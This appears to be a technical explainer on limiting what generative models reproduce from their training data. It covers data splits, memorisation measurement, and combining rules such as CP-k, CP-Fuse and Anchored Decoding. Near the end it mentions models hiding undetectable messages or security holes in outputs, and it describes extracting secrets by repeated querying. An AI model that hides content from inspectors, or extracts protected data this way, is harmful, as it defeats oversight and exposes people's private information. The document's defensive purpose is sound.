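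The damage may be tolerable for one fact. In tests by Kandpal and colleagues, accuracy fell by roughly ten percentage points when the number of relevant documents fell to a tenth. But the damage grows quickly with more facts. Removing the documents that matched a few hundred trivia questions took out about 30 percent of their collection, and moving those documents into one shard would take the same text away from the other. Most documents also reveal many facts, so the groups for different facts overlap and merge. Protecting every common fact this way would put nearly the whole collection in one shard.

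Grouping works better for secrets with few sources, if someone can list those sources. Alice's divorce appears in only a few messages, but one of them is from Bob to Charlie. Grouping by conversation would miss that message, and grouping everyone who writes to anyone else would soon include the whole company. More than 300 journalists knew about the Panama Papers, but that secret might be easier to handle because an organised project can list its members. A developer could put all those journalists' emails in one shard. The other model would then be trained on nothing about the investigation, unless someone not on the list had written about it.

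## Measure what separately trained models have in common

A developer who may have missed some source documents can also examine the trained models. If every member model can produce an item, the combined model will probably produce it too, regardless of how the members learned it. Researchers have trained models on separate data and compared them, mostly using images.

### The same face from separate photographs

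The image experiments use *diffusion models*. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and a network learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, often adding a little fresh noise at each step. The noise determines the picture, so researchers can compare two models by giving both the same noise.

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on photographs of celebrities, shrunk to 80 by 80 pixels. The two networks in a pair shared no photographs, and the researchers had removed near-duplicates. They compared pictures by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two pictures have proportional pixel values and near 0 if they are unrelated.

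| Photographs in each set | What the two models made from the same noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Two different pictures, each nearly identical to a training photograph |
| 1,000 | Pictures that resembled a training photograph, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face, which resembled no photograph in either set |

The result was the same for photographs of bedrooms and for a smaller network of a different design. The agreement was not perfect even with 100,000 faces. In one example, the two models started from the same noise, diverged about halfway through and produced images of different people.

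Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested the same trained models again. The average similarity was 0.91 when the models received the same fresh noise at every step, and 0.02 when they did not. A single model also makes different faces from different noise, so the low figure does not mean that the models had learned different things. They also got very similar pictures from two models trained on only 500 butterfly images each, so agreement does not always require 100,000 images.

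Much of this agreement comes from simple statistics. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) found that the averages and covariances of the pixels predict much of what the models generate. These are nearly the same in two large random samples from one collection. Models can still differ in fine detail. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), two models trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces gave different results when they had only a little noise to remove.

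The minimum rule treats two pictures as different outputs if a single pixel differs, so a similarity of 0.91 does not reveal the overlap Z. Vyas and colleagues also tried their approach on models trained on separate halves of a collection of small photographs. The models made similar pictures from the same noise, but k was still about 501 bits, counted over all the denoising steps. (They compare this with a typical improbability of about 7,680 bits for one picture.)

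Training time also affects how similar the models are. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and compared them throughout training. At first, the models made nearly identical pictures from the same noise. Later, each began to copy its own training photographs, and the similarity between the two models fell steadily. In other experiments, with text as well as images, the training time before copying began grew in proportion to the size of the training set.

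Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think this largely explains why image models trained on large collections do not memorise them, because training stops before copying would begin. They consider it an open question what the models learn before then.

After a document split, the minimum rule has the least to remove before copying begins, because most of what the models have learned by then is common content.

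### Agreement overall and agreement on one factor

Two models can agree closely overall and still disagree about something important. Maillard and Goldt (2026) show this in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Each training example is a list of d numbers. They vary independently with variance 1, except that one direction in the d-dimensional space has the larger variance 1 + β. This direction is the main factor. In photographs it might be the lighting, which changes many pixels together. A generative model estimates the covariances from n examples, then turns random noise into new lists with those covariances. Maillard and Goldt use three measures, each between 0 and 1:

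- *Memorisation*, m, is the similarity between a generated list and the training example closest to it.
- *Convergence*, q, is the similarity between the lists that two models, trained on separate examples, generate from the same noise.
- *Recovery of the main factor*, Q, is the similarity between the directions that the two models have estimated as the main factor.

Memorisation disappears early. When d is very large, m is about √(2 · ln(n)/n), which falls to 0.12 by 1,000 examples. Convergence increases gradually and requires a number of examples comparable to d. In the simplest version of the model, q is the square of the average of √λ, where the λs are the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance matrix (the variances along its own axes).

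Recovery begins abruptly. Writing γ for n/d, Q is zero until γ exceeds 1/β², and from then on

Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)).

For a weak factor with β = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Examples per dimension, γ | Convergence, q | Recovery of the main factor, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

At four examples per dimension, the two models generate nearly the same lists from the same noise, but their estimates of the main factor have nothing in common. This can happen because the factor is only one of d directions, so it hardly affects an average over all of them. A stronger factor can appear before the models converge. At β = 2, recovery begins at one example for every four dimensions.

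Real photographs need a different version of Q. Broad areas of light and dark account for most of the variation between photographs, and any two models learn them from a few examples, so Q is high almost from the start. Maillard and Goldt therefore break each image into waves, from coarse to fine, and give every wave the same variance. They then compare the main factor in the remaining correlations and call this measure Q*.

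To check this, they randomly shifted the waves in each photograph, which destroys these correlations but keeps each wave's strength. In their simple model, q and Q stayed the same, while Q* remained near zero. High convergence therefore did not show that the models had learned this structure, or even that the data contained it. In images from trained diffusion models, including those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, Q* rose sharply once the training sets were large enough.

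Maillard and Goldt leave the extension to text models as an open problem, but averages over prompts have the same weakness. Suppose a developer measures Z on 1,000 prompts and gets 0.95 for 999 of them and 0.01 for the last. The average is 0.949, which doesn't show that the models disagree almost completely on one prompt. A Z of 0.95 on a prompt about a secret wouldn't be reassuring either, because the models may agree on the secret. The developer has to test for a particular item to find out whether the models share it.

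### Text models trained on separate documents

In their 2023 language-model experiment, Vyas and colleagues split the web-text collection C4 and used models that are tiny by current standards. The average bound on k per token was 0.508 bits for the models with 125 million parameters and 0.228 bits for those with 350 million, corresponding to a Z of about 0.70 and 0.85. The larger models agreed more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

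An average of about 0.23 bits could also come from 977 tokens on which the models agree perfectly and 23 on which k is 10 bits. Most tokens in a text are easy to predict from grammar and context, and a private name or number may take up only one or two tokens.

More recently, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures how alike training collections are by comparing how often each word occurs in them. It uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the information, in bits, that one randomly drawn word gives about which of two collections it came from, if both are equally likely. The divergence ranges from 0 to 1.

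| Collections compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Two disjoint halves of C4 | 0.0002 bits |
| DCLM and OpenWebText, the most similar pair of different collections | 0.023 bits |
| FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText, the least similar pair | 0.056 bits |

Splitting by document therefore gives the two shards almost identical vocabularies. Using a different collection for each shard would make them at least 80 times as distinguishable by this measure, but a single word would still be very weak evidence of which shard it came from. Word counts also do not show whether both collections contain a particular fact.

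Exact sentences are less evenly spread. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) counts how often 747 sentences from novels occur in two collections, the Pile and OLMo-mix. The rank correlation between the two counts is 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* occurred about ten times in the Pile and about a hundred times in OLMo-mix, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories occurred fourteen times in the Pile and five times in OLMo-mix. Kandpal and colleagues found much higher correlations for trivia facts, but the results are not directly comparable, because all 747 sentences came from books and occurred in both collections. Still, a developer should not assume that a sentence common in one member's training data is equally common in another's.

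Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 67 models by their attention, the internal weights that set how much each token counts. Pairs from different developers with different training data had an average agreement of 0.755, almost the same as the 0.761 for all pairs. Agreement in attention does not measure overlap in output probabilities, and different training collections can still have documents in common.

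Developers often fine-tune copies of one pretrained model, as Abad and colleagues did with LLaMa2. Every member starts with everything the base model learned, and the split separates only the fine-tuning documents. If the base model trained on a novel, no member can serve as the safe model for that novel, whichever shard it is in. The common starting point also makes the members' probabilities more alike, so k may look better just when the baseline is invalid. Fine-tuning may weaken some of what the members inherit. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, a billion-parameter model no longer showed memorisation of them at the end. But that model then trained on three times as much text without them, and fine-tuning is usually much shorter than pretraining. A developer who needs the guarantee to cover the novel has to keep it out of the base model too.

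### How recall grows with the number of documents

Kandpal and colleagues counted every document that matched a trivia question, although only a third of those they checked were source documents. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) counted source documents more carefully. They took questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and searched the 97 million web documents used to train a family of small models called nanochat. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 documents, kept those that contained the answer, and used another language model to discard accidental matches.

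They found at least one source document for 66 percent of the Natural Questions and 71 percent of the SQuAD questions. The results for one model with 1.9 billion parameters show how much this matters:

| Questions | Correct with no source document found | Correct with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.8% | 19.6% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 11.4% |

Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 source documents as on questions with 1 to 5. If a fact has 60 source documents, a random split into two shards would put about 30 in each. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy on facts with around 30 source documents was still well above accuracy on the rarest facts.

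However, models with 561 million parameters got less than 1 percent of the questions exactly right even when source documents were available, and more documents did not help. A small member model may therefore fail to output a secret that a larger one would learn from the same shard.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They had 38 models list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and accurate. For the main analysis, they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve,

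quality = σ(α · log10(P) + β · log10(S) + c),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of Maillard and Goldt's factor.) The formula explained 60 percent of the variation.

In the middle of the curve, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the number of works would then lower the score by about 0.024, similar to the loss of about three percentage points estimated earlier for trivia questions. But S measures how much has been written about a topic, not how many training documents state a particular fact.

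### A test with planted facts

These averages cannot show how many source documents a particular model needs before it reveals a particular kind of secret. A developer can measure this by planting invented facts in the training data.

1. Invent facts whose answers are hard to guess, such as the birthplace of a made-up person, chosen at random from a thousand towns. Check that the collection does not already contain them.
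2. Assign each fact at random to 0, 1, 2, 10 or 100 documents. Word each document differently, mix them into the collection, then split it and train the member models as usual.
3. Write several questions about each planted fact and about the real item. For each question, measure how often each member gives the answer, and record the lowest rate among the members.
4. For each fact and for the real item, take the highest of these recorded rates across its questions. Compare the real item with the planted facts.

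The lowest rate, r, matters because the combined model states the item with probability at most r/Z. With r = 0.002, this limit is 0.25 percent if Z = 0.8 but 20 percent if Z = 0.01. The developer therefore has to record Z for each question too. Step 4 takes the highest rate across questions because a user can choose the wording.

With two shards, the planted facts should be distributed as follows:

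| Documents that state the fact | Chance that both shards have one | Average number in the shard with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 3.8 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 46 |

Suppose the recorded rate averages 0.1 percent for facts that appear in at most one document, 5 percent for facts in ten and 40 percent for facts in a hundred. If a real item has a rate of 30 percent, both members have learned it about as well as a planted fact with dozens of source documents. A developer who knew of only one source should look for others. If the developer groups source documents before splitting, they should put the planted documents through the same grouping process, which also tests whether the process finds them.

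To plant 200 facts at each level, the developer needs 22,600 documents. At 300 tokens each, they make up less than 0.01 percent of a collection of 100 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues inserted more, about 0.08 percent of such a collection, and found no loss in the models' general abilities. They randomly chose how many times to insert each text, from 0 to 256, so they could attribute differences in recall to the number of insertions.

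*Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if their training data had stated it in several sentence patterns. Repeating one sentence a hundred times could therefore make a planted fact seem harder to learn than a real one. The paper also describes 2024 work in which models gradually lost invented facts unless they were trained on them again. The planted documents should therefore be spread throughout training, as the real source documents usually are.

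The wording of the question can greatly change the result. When Wei and colleagues gave their larger model most of an invented person's biography, it supplied the missing detail nearly every time after 16 insertions. It did much worse with the name alone. They also inserted conversations between users with assigned personalities. Given a username, the model was hardly better than chance at choosing the right personality from ten, but it chose the right username from ten 34 percent of the time when given the personality, for conversations inserted 64 times. A test for Alice's divorce should therefore include the question "Who is getting divorced?" as well as questions that name her.

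*LMEnt* (2025) counts a fact as learned if the model correctly answers at least one of several questions about it. This criterion suits a test for leaks, but for the comparison with planted facts, rates are more useful than a yes or no. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a function of how often the model has seen a fact, rather than choosing a single moment at which the model has learned it.

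For short answers, the developer can directly calculate the probability that each member gives a particular answer. For longer answers, the developer has to sample many and count how often the item appears. If it appears in none of 3,000 samples, its rate is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for that question and that model.

A high recorded rate is stronger evidence than a low one. If the rate is well above that for planted facts that appear in no document, every member has probably learned the item or can infer it, and none is a safe baseline. A low rate may only mean that the questions were poor. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on what their models had memorised. They found that larger models memorise texts after fewer insertions, so the developer should repeat the test whenever it uses larger members.

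### Counterfactual memorisation

A related measure compares models trained with and without a particular document. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced it to separate the memorisation of individual documents from "common" memorisation, such as general knowledge. For a document x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

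*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) explains that both averages are taken over random subsets of the training data and over the randomness of training. The original researchers trained 400 models on different subsets. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), the high-scoring documents were generally unconventional ones, such as text in capital letters, tables, lists and multilingual text.

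A document split gives a rough estimate of the same quantity from one pair of models. If x is in the first shard, q1 was trained on it and q2 was not, so the estimate is the difference between their accuracies on x. The two models also differ in all their other training documents, which is why the full method averages over many models.

The unique passage from the earlier calculation has a high score because q1 produces it 20 percent of the time and q2 almost never does. If a hundred documents contain a common fact, however, a model trained without one of them is still trained on the other 99, and both averages might be 90 percent. The score is then zero, although the combined model will produce the fact most of the time.

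This is a sensible result for a measure designed to ignore general knowledge, but it can mislead someone looking for secrets. A score of zero could mean that none of the models can produce the content, or that all of them can. The average for models trained without x distinguishes these cases. If it is high, the models can produce the content without training on x, so removing x will not protect the content.

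Near-copies have the same effect. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. Most of the answers were unique, but 100 had four altered versions in the set, each with one token replaced. The researchers measured the score as a reduction in the model's loss, its average error in predicting the text.

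| Answers | Average score | Similarity of the model's answer to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| With four altered versions | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The answers with altered versions scored about a third as high, but the models reproduced them about five times as well. A developer who used the score to decide which texts needed protection would have ranked them in the wrong order.

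Meeus and colleagues also measured how much each text in the set helped the models predict every other text. For a unique answer, the most helpful text had on average nine times the effect of the next, compared with only 1.3 times for an answer with altered versions. A ratio close to 1 therefore suggests that a text has other sources in the training data, and the measurements show which ones. Because these measurements required 1,000 fine-tuned models for just 1,500 short texts, the method is more practical for checking a short list of suspected sources than for searching a whole collection.

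## Choose a combining rule and check what it lets through

Once the developer knows roughly what each member model can produce, they choose a rule for combining the models' probabilities. The minimum rule is one of several. All of them pass on content that every member knows well, but some are much better than others at blocking content that only one member knows. The differences are largest for short secrets and for rules that work one token at a time.

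### The geometric mean

Vyas and colleagues also propose multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root:

p(y) = √(q1(y) · q2(y)) / Z.

Z is now the sum of these square roots over all outputs. The rule goes with the average version of near access-freeness. For outputs y drawn from p, the average of log2(p(y)/q(y)) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of p from q, and k limits this average instead of the largest ratio. The proof adds the divergences from the two members:

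average of [log2(p/q1) + log2(p/q2)] = 2 · average of log2(p/√(q1·q2)) = 2 · log2(1/Z).

A KL divergence is never negative, so neither of the two divergences can exceed their sum. Therefore k ≤ 2 · log2(1/Z), whichever member is the safe model.

In the language-model experiment, the geometric mean predicted text slightly better than the minimum rule. With 350 million parameters, its loss was 3.13, compared with 3.16 for the minimum rule and 3.20 for the member models. The average k per token was 0.058 bits for the geometric mean and 0.228 bits for the minimum rule. The first figure comes from average ratios and the second from maximum ratios, so the gap doesn't mean the geometric mean is four times as protective.

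An average can stay small even if a rare output has a very large ratio. In the earlier example, q1 outputs a unique 50-token passage with probability 0.2 and q2 with probability 2^−100. The geometric mean gives the passage a probability of about 2^−51, or 4 × 10^−16. This is still negligible, but it is 2^49 times the probability under q2, the safe model, while k is 0.32 bits, the same as for the minimum rule.

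To get a promise about a set of outputs E, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the log ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with probability δ. Then

p(E) ≤ 2^((1+ε)k) · safe_C(E) + δ.

A memorised text typically has a ratio far from the average, so all of its probability may fall within δ.

### Rejecting outputs above a threshold

CP-k, another algorithm from the same paper, can start from any model p, including one trained on the whole collection, so users aren't limited to a model trained on half the data.

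1. Draw an output y from p.
2. For each member q, compute log2(p(y)/q(y)).
3. Return y if none of these values exceeds the threshold k. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

If the algorithm accepts a share ν of the draws for a prompt, its output distribution satisfies the maximum version of near access-freeness with a bound of k + log2(1/ν) bits. The algorithm needs 1/ν draws on average, and the total variation distance between its output distribution and p is at most 1 − ν. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median of the log ratios, so that the algorithm accepts half of the draws and the second term adds one bit.

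The right threshold depends on how long the protected content is. Suppose a secret has a thousand possible answers and only the first shard has a source document for it. The full model p and the member q1 both give the right answer a probability of 0.9, and q2 gives it 0.001. The log ratio of p to q2 is log2(900), or about 9.8 bits, so a threshold of 5 bits blocks the secret but a threshold of 10 lets it through. For the 50-token passage the log ratio is nearly 98 bits, so either threshold would block it.

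| Content | Minimum rule | Geometric mean | CP-k, k = 5 | CP-k, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token passage, in one shard | 10^−30 | 4 × 10^−16 | Never | Never |
| Secret with 1,000 possible answers, in one shard | 1% | 9% | Never | 90% |
| Fact with two possible answers, in both shards | 89% | 86% | 85% | 85% |

(For the last row, q1 and q2 give the right answer 0.9 and 0.8, as before, and p gives it 0.85.)

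Vyas and colleagues also describe a smooth variant of CP-k. It accepts y with probability 2^k · q(y)/p(y), where q is the member that gives y the lowest probability, and it always accepts y if that value is above one. This avoids a sudden jump at the threshold, but at k = 5 the variant would output the secret 24 percent of the time. With p = q1 and k = 0, it is the minimum rule.

The researchers demonstrated CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits. They trained image models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, after adding many copies of two other pictures to stand in for copyrighted works. The copies made up about 2 percent of the training data. A model trained on all the data visibly reproduced both pictures. The researchers deliberately put the two pictures in different shards, so each member reproduced only one of them.

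CP-k then rejected 3.5 percent of the full model's outputs. The researchers checked 2,000 samples from the resulting model by eye and by pixel difference and found no copy of either picture, so the true rate of copies is probably below 0.15 percent. The log ratios formed two separate clusters, and the higher one consisted entirely of the copies.

This result depends on all copies of each picture being in the same shard. A random split of the roughly 1,000 copies would almost certainly have put copies of both pictures in both shards. Each member would then have reproduced both pictures, the log ratios would have been small, and CP-k would have accepted the reproductions. The demonstration shows that the algorithm works once somebody has found the copies and kept each picture's copies together.

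### Combining one token at a time

CP-k accepts or rejects complete outputs, so it may need a great many draws to produce a long text. Combining the models token by token avoids this but can let a memorised passage through.

Suppose q1 has memorised the 50-token passage and gives each next token a probability of 0.99, while q2 gives it 0.25. Both models spread their remaining probability over the other tokens in the same proportions. Under the minimum rule, the passage's next token gets 0.25 and all the other tokens together get 0.01. Dividing by Z = 0.26 raises the next token's probability to 96 percent, so the combined model outputs the whole passage 14 percent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because k is 1.94 bits per token, or about 97 bits for the passage, which cancels nearly all of the 100 bits that made an accidental copy improbable.

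The geometric mean gives the next token a probability of 85 percent and the whole passage a probability of 0.03 percent. But many programs use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token, and both rules would then copy the passage in full.

Abad and colleagues designed CP-Fuse to prevent this by taking account of the text so far. For each member, the algorithm adds the KL divergence for the next token to the log ratio between the combined model's probability for the text so far and that member's. It chooses the next-token distribution that makes the larger of the two totals as small as possible. The solution has the form

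log p(y) = α · log q1(y) + β · log q2(y) + γ,

where γ makes the probabilities add up to one. The program finds α and β by trying a grid of values at every token. The token-by-token geometric mean is the special case in which both always equal one half.

Abad and colleagues prove a *balancing property*. If the text so far is more probable under q1, then either the two members' log probabilities for the text become equal on average once the next token is added, or the combined model uses q2 for that token. In the example, CP-Fuse gives the first token of the passage a probability of 76 percent, the second 52 percent and the third 27 percent. By then the text is so much more probable under q1 that CP-Fuse switches to q2, which gives every later token 25 percent. The whole passage has a probability of about 5 × 10^−30.

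The experiments used greedy decoding and member models trained for 50 passes over their texts. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact copies in the worst 5 percent of cases.

| Model | Code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member trained on the text | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| Geometric mean, token by token | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
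| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |
| Member not trained on the text | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |

CP-Fuse copied about as little as the member that had never seen the text, and lost little quality. It solved 47 percent of the problems in one programming test, compared with 42 and 43 percent for its members, and its stories were as fluent as theirs. A filter that blocks any run of ten words or symbols from the training data copied more and produced lower-quality output. It often avoided an exact match only by adding a space or a spelling mistake.

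The choice of rule matters less when the members have memorised less. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) stopped training after two passes in an earlier version of the work, *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion*. In the worst cases, the members then copied about 150 characters of code, the geometric mean copied 59 to 70, and CP-Fuse copied 45 to 47.

The earlier version also measures how similar the outputs are in meaning to the training texts. Similarity stayed high under both rules, which the researchers took as a sign that combining the models loses no semantic information. However, a code model scored 0.96 out of 1 even on the set of texts it had not been trained on, so this measure can hardly show whether particular information got through.

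### The assumption of separability

CP-Fuse relies on the assumption that a developer can divide the collection into two subsets whose protected material does not overlap. An unprotected document can be in both subsets. CP-Fuse's designers, Abad and colleagues, call this assumption the *separability of copyrighted material* and consider it reasonable if the data come from sufficiently distinct sources.

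Separability is a stronger condition than having no document in common. A review in one subset that quotes a novel in the other violates it, and so do two drawings of Snoopy by different people, one in each subset. The balancing property doesn't make up for such a violation. If both models assign a probability of 99 percent to every token of a passage, the passage is equally probable under both, and CP-Fuse also assigns each token 99 percent. The argument for CP-Fuse is that a continuation both models agree on is not protected, but this follows only if separability holds.

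Partial failures are likely to be more common. Suppose the second subset contains several altered copies of the passage, and q2 gives each of the passage's 50 tokens a probability of 95 percent. On its own, q2 would output all 50 tokens about 8 percent of the time. CP-Fuse would do so at least as often, because it never gives the passage's next token a lower probability than q2 does.

In both versions of the paper, Abad and colleagues name partial separability as a question for future research. They can't answer it with their experiments because they treat each training example as a separate protected work and put it in only one subset. Near access-freeness relies on a protected text being very improbable under at least one member, but in the earlier version they also find it unclear how far this leads to meaningful guarantees when a program samples or uses greedy decoding.

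### A strong model held near a curated one

Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues released in February 2026, needs no shards. It combines a strong model r, trained on text of all kinds, with a model s trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the algorithm finds the distribution closest to r whose KL divergence from s is within a budget of k_t bits. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

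p(y) = s(y)^w · r(y)^(1−w) / Z,

where the weight w is as small as the budget allows. If r is already within the budget, w is zero and the strong model writes the token by itself.

KL divergences add up over the tokens of a text, so if the token budgets sum to at most K, the complete text satisfies the average version of near access-freeness with a bound of K bits. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and the algorithm saves the rest for later tokens. It also reduces the starting budget if some tokens of the prompt are much more probable under r than under s, since this suggests that r has memorised the prompt. If the prompt is the first line of a famous novel, the algorithm may therefore generate the first tokens from s alone.

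He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 novels still in copyright. At settings that kept nearly all of r's fluency and factual accuracy, the method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between r and s. In one pair, r was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and s was TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the purpose. Because s is so small, the combination took only about 1.1 times as long as r alone. A variant that works on bytes instead of tokens can combine models with different vocabularies.

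The budget protects long passages much better than short secrets. In the 50-token example, with q1 as the strong model and q2 in place of s, a budget of 0.1 bits per token limits the probability of each token to about 42 percent and that of the whole passage to about 10^−19. But after 40 tokens on which the models agree, the algorithm has four unused bits. If the next token is the answer to a question with a thousand possible answers, and the models give the right one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the algorithm can use those four bits to output it half the time. Under the maximum version, the same four bits would allow it at most 1.6 percent of the time. As He and colleagues show, their guarantee can also use the maximum version, which would be the better choice for secrets.

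### What curation changes

With a document split, a work can have no safe model if both shards contain a source document for it. Anchored Decoding uses the same baseline, s, for every work, however many copies r has trained on. If a hundred private messages in r's training data mentioned Alice's divorce, s would still be a valid baseline as long as none of them was in the licensed text. This makes Anchored Decoding better than a split for secrets with many private sources.

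However, the developer now has to know what the licensed text contains. An openly licensed article can quote a novel, retell its plot closely or describe its characters in detail, and the article's author may have no right to license those parts. Cohen objected to licensed "golden" datasets because even a licensed derivative can lead a model to copy the original without permission.

Elkin-Koren and colleagues give an example from a US Supreme Court case. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith let her portrait of the musician Prince be used as a reference for one illustration, but Andy Warhol made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's pictures could infringe the copyright in Goldsmith's photograph even if the photograph was not in its training data. They add that this could happen even if Warhol's own pictures were fair use.

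The tests by He and colleagues would not reveal this problem. Their score measures how far the combined model moves from r's level of copying towards s's, so a combined model that copies as much as s gets a perfect score, however much s copies. A developer should also search the outputs of s for protected material.

Curation does not block common content that also appears in the licensed text. It rightly lets through the boiling point of water, but it may also let through a well-known character if enough openly licensed documents describe or depict it. Lawful content that s has never learned, such as the theory about Dillinger, has to fit within the budget.

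### Two baselines that disagree

Anchored Decoding can always fall back on s, so even a budget of zero is possible. A combined model that has to stay close to two different safe models has no such fallback. Proposition 2 of Elkin-Koren and colleagues puts a limit on what any rule can achieve. If the total variation distance between q1 and q2 is at least α, then for every distribution p there is some output y with

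p(y) ≥ min(q1(y), q2(y)) / (2(1 − α)).

The proof uses a set of outputs E to which q1 gives at least α more probability than q2 does. Such a set exists because the safe models are at least α apart. It follows that q2 gives at most 1 − α to E, and q1 gives at most 1 − α to the outputs outside E. Any distribution p must put at least half of its probability either inside E or outside it. In either case, one of the safe models gives those same outputs at most 1 − α in total, so p must give some output at least 1/(2(1 − α)) times the probability that model gives it.

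If α is the exact distance, then 1 − α is the overlap Z, and k must be at least log2(1/Z) − 1. If p(y) ≤ 2^k · min(q1(y), q2(y)) for every output y, summing both sides over all outputs gives 1 ≤ 2^k · Z, so k must be at least log2(1/Z), which is a slightly sharper limit. The minimum rule achieves this value. No other rule can give a smaller k in the maximum version with the same two safe models, so a developer who needs a smaller k has to change the models.

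Elkin-Koren and colleagues draw a wider lesson, which they call "no free lunch". Content that influences its own safe model must also influence all the others, or the combined model will suppress it, as in the earlier example of lawful parodies of a song.

A single curated baseline satisfies this condition automatically, but adding the song to its training data would remove the song's protection as well as allow the parodies. Elkin-Koren and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition so that a safe model blocks an output only if an established link connects it to the protected work. Someone would then have to define such links and find a way to detect them.

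### When unique text comes out anyway

Even a passage in a single document is protected only if the members overlap enough on the prompt. In the extreme case, Cohen's training algorithm, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, looks up documents by their ideas. The minimum rule then always outputs the memorised document, and k is too large to be meaningful (300 bits in the earlier calculation). The proof requires that no other document has the same ideas and that the underlying model gives every text a nonzero probability.

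A user can get a model to copy protected text without knowing its wording. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about going through life, coping with fear and loneliness, and being in charge of one's actions could return Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Cohen calls a training algorithm *tainted* if one fixed method of using its models can copy training documents from any collection, given only a document's ideas. A user who follows that method cannot be to blame for the copying, because nobody could know the wording of every document in every possible collection.

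Other rules handle this model differently. CP-k would reject the document every time and never return an answer, unless its threshold were above 300 bits. Consensus sampling avoids an endless search by letting the combined model abstain. The balancing property of CP-Fuse does not apply, because it requires both members to give every token some probability, and q1 gives none to any text except the document. Anchored Decoding could use the curated model's answer instead, as long as that model had not learned the document.

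Although real language models are not lookup tables, ordinary memorisation was enough in the token-by-token example for the minimum rule to output a unique passage 14 percent of the time. Cohen also considers the experimental attacks on these methods good evidence that some of the methods may fail to prevent infringement.

### Repeated questions

The bounds add up over repeated questions, so one hundred answers at 0.32 bits each have a combined bound of 32 bits, or a factor of about four billion.

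Cohen's proof that a user can reconstruct a whole collection shows how small leaks accumulate. For k below one, the model answers each prompt with a 0 or a 1, and the safe model gives each answer with equal probability. Prompt j asks for the jth bit of the collection, and the model answers correctly with probability 2^k/2. At k = 0.1 this is 53.6 percent, so a single answer is only slightly better than a guess, but the majority of about 1,050 answers is right 99 percent of the time. The user can repeat this for every bit, and the number of questions grows only moderately with the size of the collection.

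The same approach works on the secret with a thousand possible answers and a source document in only one shard. The minimum rule gives the right answer about 1 percent of the time and each wrong answer only about 0.1 percent of the time, because q1 makes all the wrong answers improbable. After 3,000 answers, the right one will have come up about 30 times and a typical wrong one about three times. A user who counts the answers can therefore pick out the secret, even though a 1 percent rate looks safe.

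## Apply the test to unsafe outputs

A developer can also combine models to block dangerous outputs, whether or not they copy anything. For example, a program may contain a hidden security hole, or a picture may carry a secret message (*steganography*). Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that a model can hide a message in a picture so well that no inspector could detect it. But such a model gives that exact picture a much higher probability than other models do, so comparing the models' probabilities can flag the picture.

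Their method is *consensus sampling*, which they released in November 2025 and have since revised. It needs n models, a number s of them that the developer expects to be safe, and a limit R on the number of attempts. The developer does not have to know which models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the program does the following:

1. Pick one of the n models at random and draw an output y from it. This amounts to drawing from the average of the n distributions.
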